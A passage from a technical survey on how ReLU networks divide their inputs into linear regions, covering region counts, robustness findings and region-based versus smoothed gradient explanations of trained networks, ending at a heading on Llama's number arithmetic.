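where k now has a direction as well as a size. To transform the shape, Rahaman and colleagues reduce the region to its faces, each face to its edges, and so on down to the corners. Each step divides the result by the frequency. In almost all directions, high frequencies therefore fade at least as fast as 1/|k|^(d+1).

The exception is a direction perpendicular to a boundary between regions. A wave in that direction is constant along the boundary, so the reduction stops there and the strength can fade as slowly as 1/|k|². The strength at high frequencies is also at most proportional to the number of regions times the steepest slope, so a network needs many regions or steep slopes to produce strong high frequencies.

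In principle, then, the regions and the waves determine each other, but one description can be much longer than the other. Describing the tent takes three kinks or infinitely many waves. A sine is a single wave, but approximating it to within 0.001 takes about 70 straight pieces per period, and no finite number of pieces covers all its periods. Five kinks describe the five-unit network exactly. If its graph from 0 to 2π repeated forever, its Fourier series would contain waves at 1, 5, 7, 11 and so on times the basic frequency, with heights falling as 1, 1/25, 1/49 and 1/121. A single wave therefore summarizes the network very well on that interval, but the actual network doesn't repeat outside it.

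Rahaman and colleagues also found that ReLU networks learn low frequencies first. They trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sines that repeated between 5 and 50 times over the input range. The network learned the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency sine had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

This doesn't mean that networks doing modular addition should prefer low frequencies in their lookup tables, because Rahaman's frequencies describe how the output changes as the input varies continuously. With one-hot inputs, all pairs of different numbers are equally far apart, so a table that repeats 50 times over the full range of numbers is no harder to store than one that repeats once. Nanda and colleagues' main network accordingly used frequencies from 14 to 52.

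### Reusing trained weights

If a network has captured the structure of one curve, its weights might help it learn a related one. *Architecture Shapes Transfer Specificity in Implicit Neural Representations* (Eng, 2026) tested this with ReLU networks, sine networks, and ReLU networks that receive fixed random sines and cosines of the input ("Fourier features"). Each network first learned the curve √(x² + 0.5²) and then trained briefly on √(x² + 0.55²). The table gives the loss of a network trained from scratch divided by the loss of the pretrained one, so larger numbers mean more useful weights. For comparison, Eng repeated the test with pairs of random curves.

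| Network | Related curves | Random curves |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10.7 | 0.41 |
| Sine | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| Fourier features | 33.1 | 1.96 |

The sine networks benefited more than the ReLU networks on related curves, but they benefited almost as much on random curves as on related ones. Eng concludes that sine networks reuse weights broadly, while ReLU networks reuse them more selectively. But the random curves had nearly the same mix of frequencies as the original curves, because Eng made them by scrambling the phases of the originals' waves and keeping the amplitudes. The sine networks may have been reusing those frequencies.

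The pattern also depends on the settings. On a second family of curves, halving the scale of a sine network's starting weights cut the benefit on random curves from 16.3 to 2.9, while the benefit on related curves fell only from 23.0 to 20.9. In tests on fluid flow and other physical equations, no architecture was best in every case.

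## How linear regions move during the training of classifiers

Fourier accounts describe where a network's weights end up. Humayun and colleagues instead tried to explain training by tracking how the boundaries between linear regions move relative to the data. They mainly studied image classifiers and attributed improvements late in training to boundaries moving away from the training images. Later experiments reproduced much of this movement but cast doubt on its claimed effect.

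### Counting boundaries near an input

The local complexity of a network at an input is the number of units whose boundaries pass through a small neighbourhood of that input. To estimate it, Humayun and colleagues choose P random directions at right angles to one another. The neighbourhood's corners are the 2P points that lie a distance r from the input, on either side of it, along these directions. If a first-layer unit's preactivation is positive at some corners and negative at others, its boundary cuts the neighbourhood, and the unit adds one to the count. They then pass the corners through the layer and apply the same test to the next layer's units. Most of the experiments use 25 directions and r = 0.005.

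The example network has inputs x₁ and x₂, first-layer preactivations equal to those inputs, and one second-layer unit with preactivation ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5. The neighbourhood is centred on (0.3, 0.1), with r = 0.2 and directions along the axes.

| Corner | First unit | Second unit | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
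| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The first unit is positive at every corner, while the other two change sign, so the local complexity is 2. The two boundaries don't cross inside the neighbourhood, so they divide it into three linear regions. Around (0.6, 0.5), no unit changes sign, so the local complexity is 0.

The test is exact for the first layer but approximate for later ones, because earlier layers bend the neighbourhood and the method follows only its corners. Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for r up to 0.014 in a convolutional network (an image network that applies the same small filters across the picture). They also compared the estimate with exact region counts at 20 points during training, and both followed the same pattern.

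*SplineCam* (2023) introduced the method used for the exact counts, which computes every region boundary that crosses a two-dimensional slice of the input space. A slice through three training images shows how the regions are arranged between them, but it covers only a tiny part of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### A fall, a rise and a second fall

In the main MNIST experiment, a four-layer ReLU network, 200 units wide, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 100,000 steps. Local complexity near the images first fell, then rose, then fell again from about step 10,000. Convolutional networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. A ResNet18 (a deeper convolutional network with connections that skip layers) trained on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, reached a particularly high local complexity during the rise.

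In the MNIST network, the count also fell around random points during the last phase, so the region boundaries hadn't simply spread out. SplineCam slices showed them gathering near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration. In a related network that started from enlarged weights, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions late in training, while two slices of equal area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

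Geometry gives a reason to expect boundaries there. Balestriero and colleagues explain that the decision boundary between two classes is a single hyperplane from the last layer, folded wherever it meets the boundaries of earlier layers. A decision boundary that curves closely around the data therefore needs many other boundaries near it. Humayun and colleagues add that these boundaries let the output change steeply between classes while staying nearly flat around the images. They don't know why the migration happens so late.

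The second fall coincided with a late rise in robustness. Humayun and colleagues measured robustness with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes an image to raise the loss, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images began to rise after about 10,000 steps and was nearly as high as on ordinary images after 200,000. They call this delayed robustness and treat it as a form of grokking.

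Region migration came too late to explain ordinary generalisation in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In the MNIST networks, which had various depths, test accuracy peaked during the first fall. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it peaked during the rise, while boundaries were accumulating around the data. Migration could explain generalisation only in networks that generalise late, such as those with enlarged starting weights.

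Batch normalisation is a further difficulty because it rescales each unit's preactivations using their mean and spread over a batch of examples, which tends to keep the unit's boundary close to the data. With batch normalisation, delayed robustness disappeared from the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the count near the data kept rising in a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet collection. Humayun and colleagues point out that nearly all high-performing networks use batch normalisation. Good generalisation evidently doesn't require boundaries to leave the data.

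### Regions and circuits

Humayun and colleagues relate their account to circuits, the parts of a network that interpretability researchers identify as carrying out a computation. They treat the units that are on in a linear region as a circuit, so crossing into a neighbouring region adds one unit to the circuit or removes one. On this view, local complexity measures how many different circuits operate near an input, and region migration reduces that number. They connect this reduction to the "cleanup" phase that Nanda and colleagues described in networks trained on modular addition, when a network discards what it had memorised.

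But "circuit" can mean either a set of active units or a procedure that the units carry out. In the nine-unit circuit for combining permutations of three objects, each of the 36 input pairs turns on a different set of three units. Counting these sets would give 36 circuits, while Wu and colleagues found one procedure that handles every pair. The relation between the units' weights makes it a single procedure, and counting active sets leaves that relation out.

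### Modular addition without linear regions

Humayun and colleagues also found that local complexity near the data fell while a transformer trained on modular addition was generalising, which they describe as region migration. However, the transformer used GELUs, which aren't exactly linear over any interval, so it had no linear regions.

The procedure still gives a number, because it only checks whether preactivations change sign. A GELU's curvature at a preactivation u is φ(u)(2 − u²), where φ is the standard normal density. The curvature is greatest at zero, so a sign change locates the middle of the bend. But the bend is broad, with curvature still at 91 percent of its maximum at u = 0.3. At u = 3, the curvature is about 4 percent of the maximum in size and has the opposite sign.

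A sign change marks something close to a kink only when the preactivations are large, so the meaning of the count depends on their scale. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by ten makes its bend ten times narrower in the input space without changing the count. The modular-addition result thus shows that fewer units had preactivations near zero around the data as the network generalised. Showing that the function became straighter there would require measuring its curvature.

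A ReLU network learning the same task might not show the same fall. Swaroop's ideal square-wave units have a preactivation of exactly zero for half of all input pairs, so as a network approached that solution, many of its region boundaries would pass directly through the data.

### Late robustness under stronger attacks

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) gave a mathematical basis for the proposed link with robustness. They define local complexity as the density of boundaries around the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases. For networks with one output, they prove that this density, plus some correction terms, is at least a constant times the average steepness of the output. The constant depends on how strongly later layers can amplify a change. If that amplification is limited, few boundaries near the data therefore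 imply gentle slopes. In their MNIST experiment, density again fell late in training, along with steepness, while adversarial accuracy rose.

Small slopes do not guarantee robustness. Dividing every score by a thousand would make the slopes a thousand times smaller without changing any answer, so the slopes must be small relative to the correct class's lead over the others. Small slopes can also make an attack like PGD fail without making the network more robust, because the attack follows the gradient.

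According to experiments in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026), this problem accounts for much of the late robustness. The researchers reproduced both the late resistance to PGD and the fall in local complexity, then traced them to two side effects of training long after the network has fitted its data.

One comes from Adam, the optimiser Humayun and colleagues used. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant δ, which magnifies the gradients once they are tiny. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual δ of 10⁻⁸, the multiplier can reach 100,000, and training becomes unstable. Raising δ to 10⁻⁴ limits the multiplier to 10. The AMSGrad optimiser instead divides by the largest gradient size it has recorded.

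The other side effect comes from rounding. The cross-entropy loss falls as the probability of the right answer rises, so it keeps falling as that answer's score moves further ahead of the others. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 17 over every other score is enough for the loss to round to zero. At larger leads the gradient also rounds to zero, which gives PGD no direction to search even if a successful attack exists. The authors call these errors softmax collapse.

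| MNIST training | Late resistance to PGD | Local complexity near training images |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, Adam | yes | falls late |
| Squared error, AMSGrad | no | rises, then levels off |
| Cross-entropy, 32-bit | yes | drops sharply |
| Cross-entropy, 64-bit | no | stable |

These controls show that neither the second fall nor the late resistance is inevitable. The falls also coincided with instability and a growing number of dead units, which are off for every training image. A dead unit's boundary no longer separates any of those images, so dying units may partly explain the falls.

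Stronger attacks removed most of the apparent robustness. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 networks kept practically no accuracy when van den Beemt and colleagues changed pixels by up to 0.06 using either AutoAttack+ (a combination of attacks) or a version of PGD that rescales the scores first. The MNIST networks kept some robustness. This might be real, perhaps because the instability left a smaller effective network, or the attacks might have missed some weaknesses. Humayun and colleagues had reported increased robustness against AutoAttack as well, in a network that generalised late.

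### Massive activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for region migration. Massive activations are a few entries in a network's internal representation that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a representation x to the boundary of a unit with weights w and bias b is

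|w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. One huge entry in x can make this distance large for many units at once.

Suppose a unit has weights w = (0.1, 1) and bias b = 0. The point (1, 1) lies about 1.1 from the unit's boundary, while (1000, 1) lies about 100 from it, even though the unit gives the first entry little weight. The paper proves that a large enough entry leaves a whole neighbourhood free of boundaries if it dominates the representation and no unit gives it too little weight. The proof covers ReLU networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. It doesn't cover attention or normalisation.

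Fahradyan and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting the largest activations to zero in three transformers. For comparison, they also set the same number of random activations to zero. ViT Tiny classifies images, while GPT and Pythia 160M predict text. The "unchanged" column gives the share of predictions that stay the same under attack.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged | Local complexity |
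|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the large activations consistently brings boundaries closer to the representations. In a residual network trained on MNIST, removing the dominant activation also raised the number of regions in a slice of the last layer's input space from 3,083 to 4,558. These results are good evidence that large activations keep representations away from boundaries.

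The evidence about robustness is weaker. Setting a huge entry to zero changed the representation far more than removing a few typical ones, and it also lowered accuracy. Fahradyan and colleagues describe earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average values hardly affected performance. A better control would therefore change the representation by the same amount in another direction.

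Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack, so their robustness results don't depend on PGD alone. But they allowed much smaller changes to the image than van den Beemt and colleagues, with a limit of 0.0025 instead of 0.06 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Both results can be right if late training protects the network against tiny changes but not larger ones. Fahradyan and colleagues trained their own networks with Adam, so repeating the experiments with AMSGrad would show whether massive activations and region migration still appear when training is stable.

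### Region density and generalisation

Counting boundaries doesn't measure how much the function bends at each one. If we shrank the tent from the first section to a hundredth of its height, it would keep all its kinks and regions but be almost flat.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in practice in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*. They counted the regions along short paths between shifted copies of training images and measured how far the output deviated from a straight line, which they call absolute deviation. The two measures were only weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27.

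They then replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with wrong ones, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. Absolute deviation rose on at least 99 percent of paths in both architectures. Region density rose on most paths in ResNet18 but on almost none in VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network.

Density also failed to predict test error as ResNet18 got wider. The error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again. Absolute deviation followed the peak and the second fall, but density rose throughout. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) suggests why. It finds that the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units, so a wider network has more places to bend, whether or not it bends much at any of them.

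These comparisons between networks are consistent with the fall in density that Humayun and colleagues observed within a single network, but they undermine the inference that a network with few regions generalises well. Patel and Montúfar leave a bound on generalisation to future work.

Other region statistics can be even less informative. Gaines and Bi prove that, outside special cases, the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the number of network inputs, whatever the weights. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the limit is 1,568 both before and after training.

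### Which function the network learned

Local complexity depends only on the hidden units, so it can't identify the function a network computes. For example, rearranging the output weights of a network that adds correctly modulo 97 can make it always report the next number up, which makes every answer wrong without moving any region or boundary. Local complexity can't identify a network's frequencies either. Relabelling the inputs and outputs of a one-hot network can turn one correct solution into another with different frequencies, without changing the average local complexity over all input pairs.

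Region counts show where a ReLU network can bend. The change in slope at each boundary shows how much it bends. Describing what the network computes requires the affine maps themselves or a shorter account of how they fit together. A Fourier description can supply such an account for modular addition. Nobody has an equally compact one for the MNIST networks, so the location of their boundaries remains useful.

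Instead of counting regions, *Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far from an image a linear approximation to an MNIST network stayed accurate. Before training, this distance was only 0.2 to 0.4. After training, it was about 0.4 in the directions that affected the network most and about 1.2 in those that affected it least. This supports the idea that training makes the function more linear near the data, but more in some directions than others, which a single region count per image would hide.

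Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) also examine the affine maps in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, a later paper from the same research group as Humayun and colleagues. They call a network normal-aligned if, at each training input, its output responds only to changes along the direction of that input. Each training example then acts as a template for itself. They prove that, for data with little usable structure between examples, such maps minimise the training loss under a limit on the maps' size and are as robust as possible under a related constraint. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, a weaker form of this alignment increased as the network generalised.

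That measure contains more information than a region count, but the theorem doesn't explain how the network gets new sums right. The theorem holds for any training labels, so it would also apply to an addition table with randomly shuffled answers. Training the same transformer on such a table would show whether alignment depends on learning to add or also appears when a network only memorises.

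## Exact explanations by region against smoothed explanations

A full list of a network's affine maps is usually far too long to use, but computing the map for one input takes little more work than running the network. That map explains the output at that input exactly, and several methods present it as the explanation. Researchers studying image classifiers more often smooth the network's slopes until people can read them, so the result no longer matches the network.

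### The map for one input

Suppose a network accepts or rejects applications using two numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three ReLU units and accepts when this score is positive:

score = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₂ − 1).

For the input (1, 0.5), the preactivations are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so only the first two units are on. Dropping the third unit and removing the ReLUs from the other two gives the map for this region:

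2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.

Near this input, then, a small rise in x₁ adds three times as much to the score as the same rise in x₂.

| Input | Region's formula | Network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |

The last input turns the second unit off and the third on, so the formula no longer applies. The input (1, 0.5) is 0.35, 0.35 and 0.5 away from the three units' boundaries, so the formula holds for any change to that input smaller than 0.35.

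Deeper networks work the same way. With two hidden layers, the matrix of slopes is W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁, where the W's are the weight matrices and each S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off.

### OpenBox and ReLU Region Reasoning

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, based their OpenBox method on this idea. They proved that each region is a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape with no dents), because every unit contributes linear inequalities. OpenBox computes maps only for regions that contain training examples. They tested it on points in a plane and on small greyscale images of two pairs of clothing types from Fashion-MNIST. They also trained versions of the networks with sparse, non-negative weights.

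| Task | Hidden units | Possible on/off patterns | Regions used | Regions used with sparse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

Computing the map and boundaries of one region in a network that classifies clothing takes about 16,000 multiplications by their formula. The maps reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME is a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. On coats and pullovers, its approximations were often far from the network's predictions.

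An exact map can still be hard to read. For coats and pullovers, it is a cluttered picture of 784 weights, one per pixel. The sparse network gave clearer pictures that highlighted collars and shoulders, with almost the same test accuracy (86.7 percent against 86.8).

That network was also close to being a single linear classifier. One region held 98 percent of its training images, and the region's map classified 89.4 percent of those correctly. Dividing the images among regions seems to have mattered little, although Chu and colleagues compare it to "divide and conquer", with a few awkward images set aside so that the rest are easier to separate. Applied to every training image, that map would get at least 88 percent right, while the ordinary linear model they trained for comparison got 84.7 percent. Most of the network's advantage on the training images therefore came from a better linear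 classifier.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) use the same maps in a method called ReLU Region Reasoning. They tested networks with one, two and three hidden layers on five standard datasets and counted the regions that contained training examples.

| Data | Training examples | 8 hidden units | 12 hidden units | 28 hidden units |
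|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 120 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 168 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone sensors | about 25,600 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | about 203,000 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam emails | about 3,700 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

With 28 units, the spam network had fewer than two training emails per region. The test emails fell into 507 regions, and 235 of those contained no training email. Each map has 116 numbers, so the maps for the training regions contain about 230,000 numbers in total, roughly two hundred times as many as the network has weights and biases.

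On MNIST digits, networks that received raw pixels had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. Adding convolutional layers in front reduced the count to between 3,227 and 6,623. But Barua and colleagues treated those layers as fixed preprocessing, so the resulting maps explain the network's output in terms of 128 learned features, which still need to be explained.

They also compared how much explanations changed over 50 runs with different random seeds. On the spam data, the rank correlation between runs was 0.09 for LIME, 0.51 for SHAP (which estimates each input's contribution by averaging over combinations of inputs) and exactly 1 for their method. Their method was guaranteed to score 1 because computing a region's map involves no randomness. This consistency is convenient for someone debugging a network, but it has no bearing on whether the explanation is useful.

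Two of the method's outputs are less exact than Barua and colleagues suggest. They convert contributions to the scores into contributions to the probabilities by multiplying by the slope of the softmax (the function that converts scores into probabilities). But the softmax curves even inside a region. If the example network's score were the accepting class's lead over the rejecting one, the probability of acceptance at (1, 0.5) would be 0.82. Increasing x₁ by 0.3 keeps the input inside the region and raises the probability to 0.92, while the estimate from the slope is 0.95.

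The other problem affects their estimates of how far an input can move before it leaves its region. On the iris data they report a median of 0.145 standard deviations for two hidden layers and 0.109 for three. They divide each unit's preactivation by the length of the unit's weights. In later layers this gives a distance in the outputs of the previous layer, and the earlier layers may have stretched or shrunk the original distances. Dividing instead by the length of the preactivation's gradient with respect to the network's inputs would fix this.

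### Rules made from boundaries

A region's boundaries can also serve as an explanation. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use these boundaries to answer "why" and "why not" questions about controllers for autonomous systems.

To build a "why" explanation, the method lists the inequalities that define the input's region, adds the condition that the chosen answer scores highest, and removes any redundant conditions. For the input (1, 0.5), the region requires x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1, and acceptance requires 3x₁ + x₂ > 2. The acceptance condition follows from the first two inequalities, so the method drops it. The remaining three conditions form a correct rule, because any input that meets them is accepted.

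To answer "why not reject?", the method looks for the region with the fewest changed units in which a rejection is possible. No rejection is possible in the original region or after changing one unit. Switching the second unit off and the third on makes rejection possible, since the point (0.5, 3) scores −1. The explanation is therefore that x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1.

Breaking both conditions in this explanation does not guarantee a different decision. For example, the input (1.5, 2) breaks both but scores 2, so the network still accepts it. Woods and colleagues call such an explanation minimally complete, but it only identifies a region where the decision could be different. To know what would change the decision, a user would also need the score condition inside that region.

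Woods and colleagues analyse in theory how much computation the explanations require, but test no networks. A "why" explanation requires solving about one linear program per unit, to check whether each inequality can fail while the others hold. A "why not" search may have to visit up to 2ⁿ regions for n units, though they expect it to stop much sooner. The worst case for the 28-unit spam network is about 268 million regions.

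The length of the rules is also a problem. Before any pruning, a "why" rule for that network has 29 inequalities, each with 57 coefficients and a constant. Explaining one decision therefore takes 1,682 numbers, more than the network's 1,110 parameters.

Listing the region's corners might be clearer when there are few inputs, but the list can grow with the network. Woods and colleagues put the maximum number of corners at 2ᵈ for d inputs and conclude that the list doesn't grow. With two inputs, their maximum is four, but a region can be a hexagon, and further units can add corners by cutting off existing ones. Giving only the smallest and largest value of each input would keep the length fixed but include points outside the region.

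### Regions as the unit of explanation

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) made the more ambitious proposal of replacing the usual units of explanation in a network, single neurons and directions (weighted combinations of neurons). Many neurons respond to unrelated things. One in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A direction's effect also changes when it is scaled. For example, multiplying a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar by a constant can make the network classify the picture as a cheetah, because neurons in later layers switch on or off.

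Neighbouring regions differ by one unit, so they usually apply similar maps. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature is a group of nearby regions, and they tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and versions of the language model GPT-2. (GPT-2 uses GELUs, so its regions are only approximate.)

The first prediction was that small regions have a single meaning even where directions have several. When activations were grouped by similarity, most groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the on/off patterns alone also worked. However, directions found with a standard method mostly had one meaning too, which a strong version of the proposal wouldn't lead us to expect.

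The second was that boundaries are denser between different classes. In the trained InceptionV1, there were slightly more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference grew towards the output. The difference didn't appear in an untrained network.

The third was that a direction stops meaning the same thing where it crosses many boundaries. This mostly did not hold. As the activations shrank towards zero, they passed through a dense shell of boundaries, about halfway to the origin in the examples shown. As they grew, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. Black and colleagues were unsure whether using regions was worth the effort.

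In an online discussion of the paper, Neel Nanda raised the problem that transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Rescaling preserves an activation's direction but might move it into a different region, so Nanda expected training to favour meaningful directions. The authors agreed that this was reasonable, but replied that a network can have both directions and regions, since regions whose boundaries all pass through the origin are essentially sets of directions. They added that regions matter only for what a perfectly linear model can't explain.

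Nanda answered that explaining a network with directions doesn't assume it is linear. One can interpret the directions before and after a non-linear layer and work out how the layer turns one set into the other, as in modular addition. Every ReLU network manipulates regions, even one with random weights, so the case for using regions depends on showing that they make it easier to see what a network has learned.

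The comparison with an untrained InceptionV1 somewhat weakens that objection, since random weights didn't produce the same pattern of boundaries. But the pattern is faint, and knowing that boundaries are denser between classes doesn't explain how the network separates them. The results on modular addition also support both sides. Nanda and colleagues used directions to describe the inputs and outputs of the ReLU layer, but the step between them stayed unexplained until Yip and colleagues took the ReLU's corner into account.

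The evidence from grouping is weaker still. Sharkey said in the discussion that the GPT-2 groups consisted of whole activation vectors from the hidden layer. One commenter replied that we should expect nearby vectors to share a meaning anyway. A harder test would take one direction with several meanings and check whether those meanings fall into separate groups along it.

Another commenter asked how regions could help separate "duck" from "sunny" in a picture of a duck on a sunny day. The authors called this a major open question, because a group of nearby regions may combine several features. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *AXRP* (episode 41), Sharkey described a later method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

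The number of regions makes any such grouping difficult. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and 256 ReLU units per layer to track nested brackets. Over 220,738 samples, McCann found 67,313 different on/off patterns in the first layer. The second layer had 145,834, or about three samples for every two patterns.

Those ReLU layers have no biases, so all their boundaries pass through the origin, as in the reply to Nanda. Rescaling a layer's input therefore never moves it to another region, but there are still a very large number of patterns, each with its own 64 × 64 matrix. Writing out all the matrices for the second layer would take about 600 million numbers, while the layer itself has 32,768 weights.

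### Why raw heat maps look grainy

For an image classifier, a region's map has one slope for each pixel value. Researchers usually call these slopes the gradient and display them as a heat map of the pixels that affect the score. In ReLU networks, the heat map tends to look grainy.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that this grain comes largely from the network itself. The kinks in a ReLU network's output give it high-frequency waves whose strength falls slowly as frequency rises, as in Rahaman and colleagues' formula. These waves describe how the score changes with the pixel values, whereas grain is variation across the heat map. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a link between the two for images and other data in which neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated. The more slowly the strength of the high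 frequencies falls in the network's function, the more slowly it falls in the heat map. The proof relies on a simplified theory of very wide networks, so they also tested the idea by training networks.

They replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus,

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βu)),

which rounds off the corner and approaches the ReLU as β grows. At β = 0.9 the rounding is considerable: the function equals 0.77 at u = 0, where a ReLU gives 0. They trained otherwise identical convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten random starts each, and stopped at a fixed validation accuracy for each dataset. On average, the heat maps became rougher as β rose, on every dataset.

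### What smoothing changes

SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. For one ReLU with a preactivation of −0.1, the true slope is 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the unit is on in 31 percent of the copies, so the average slope is 0.31. This average is the slope of the noise-averaged function, so the smoothed heat map exactly explains that function, called a surrogate, rather than the network itself.

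If f is the network and f̃ the surrogate, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the training data. For the raw gradient f̃ is f, so the gap is zero. Most methods never write down their surrogate, however, so the gap is hard to compute directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead measure roughness by the expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

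where S(ω) is the share of the heat map's power at spatial frequency ω. They use the change in EF from the raw gradient as a stand-in for the gap. The reasoning is that smoothing mostly removes high frequencies, and taking slopes magnifies exactly those.

The table gives averages, in units of 10⁻⁴, over 1,000 images for networks trained on Imagenette. Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

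| Method | ReLU: EF | ReLU: change | SoftPlus (β = 0.9): EF | SoftPlus: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad reduces the ReLU network's expected frequency by about a quarter. The SoftPlus network's raw gradient is smoother than the SmoothGrad explanation, without any surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that explanations can be smoother without becoming less faithful. This is true if one can choose the activation function before training, but it doesn't help explain an existing ReLU network, because the SoftPlus heat map is faithful only to the SoftPlus network.

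The change in EF is also an imperfect stand-in for the gap. A large change shows that the heat map has changed, but the map can also change while its EF barely does. For example, turning a heat map upside down doesn't change its EF, even though it now highlights the wrong part of the image. The low figure for integrated gradients therefore shows only that its maps are about as rough as the raw ones.

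In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, every method in the table except Grad-CAM changed the expected frequency by 0.001 or less. That network uses GELUs, but Mehrpanah and colleagues also compared ReLU and GELU transformers and concluded that the small changes were due more to the architecture than to the activation function.

### Length and accuracy

A region's map matches the network exactly, but only inside that region. Covering more inputs takes more maps, and in the spam and bracket networks the list of maps is far longer than the list of weights it is meant to explain. Smoothing makes a single picture easier to read but loses the exact match. With Grad-CAM, the loss can be large. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from a 7 × 7 grid, or 49 numbers for an image with about 50,000 pixels. It also roughly halves the expected frequency, from 0.263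 to 0.133, the largest change of any method tested on that network.

But the smoothed slope can predict the network's behaviour more accurately than the exact slope. For example, if a function's slope alternates between 3 and −1 on pieces of width 0.1, raising the input by 1 always raises the output by 1. The smoothed slope, 1, predicts this correctly, while the exact slope predicts a rise of 3 or a fall of 1. The explanation gap still assigns the smoothed slope a squared error of 4 at every point, because it compares slopes and not predictions.

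Which explanation is more faithful depends on how large a change to the input the user has in mind. For a change that stays inside the region, no explanation is more faithful than the region's own map. In Barua and colleagues' digit networks, almost every image has a region to itself, so that map seldom applies to a second image.

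## How Llama adds numbers without piecewise-linear units

An affine map describes a ReLU network exactly within each region only because a ReLU is linear on either side of its corner. Llama, Meta's family of open language models, uses smooth units without corners, and researchers have found sines and cosines in its activations for numbers. This doesn't guarantee that a smooth description is more faithful here than in a ReLU network, because a wave can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answers. Llama's waves also don't have the periods we would expect from small networks trained on modular addition.

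### Gated units

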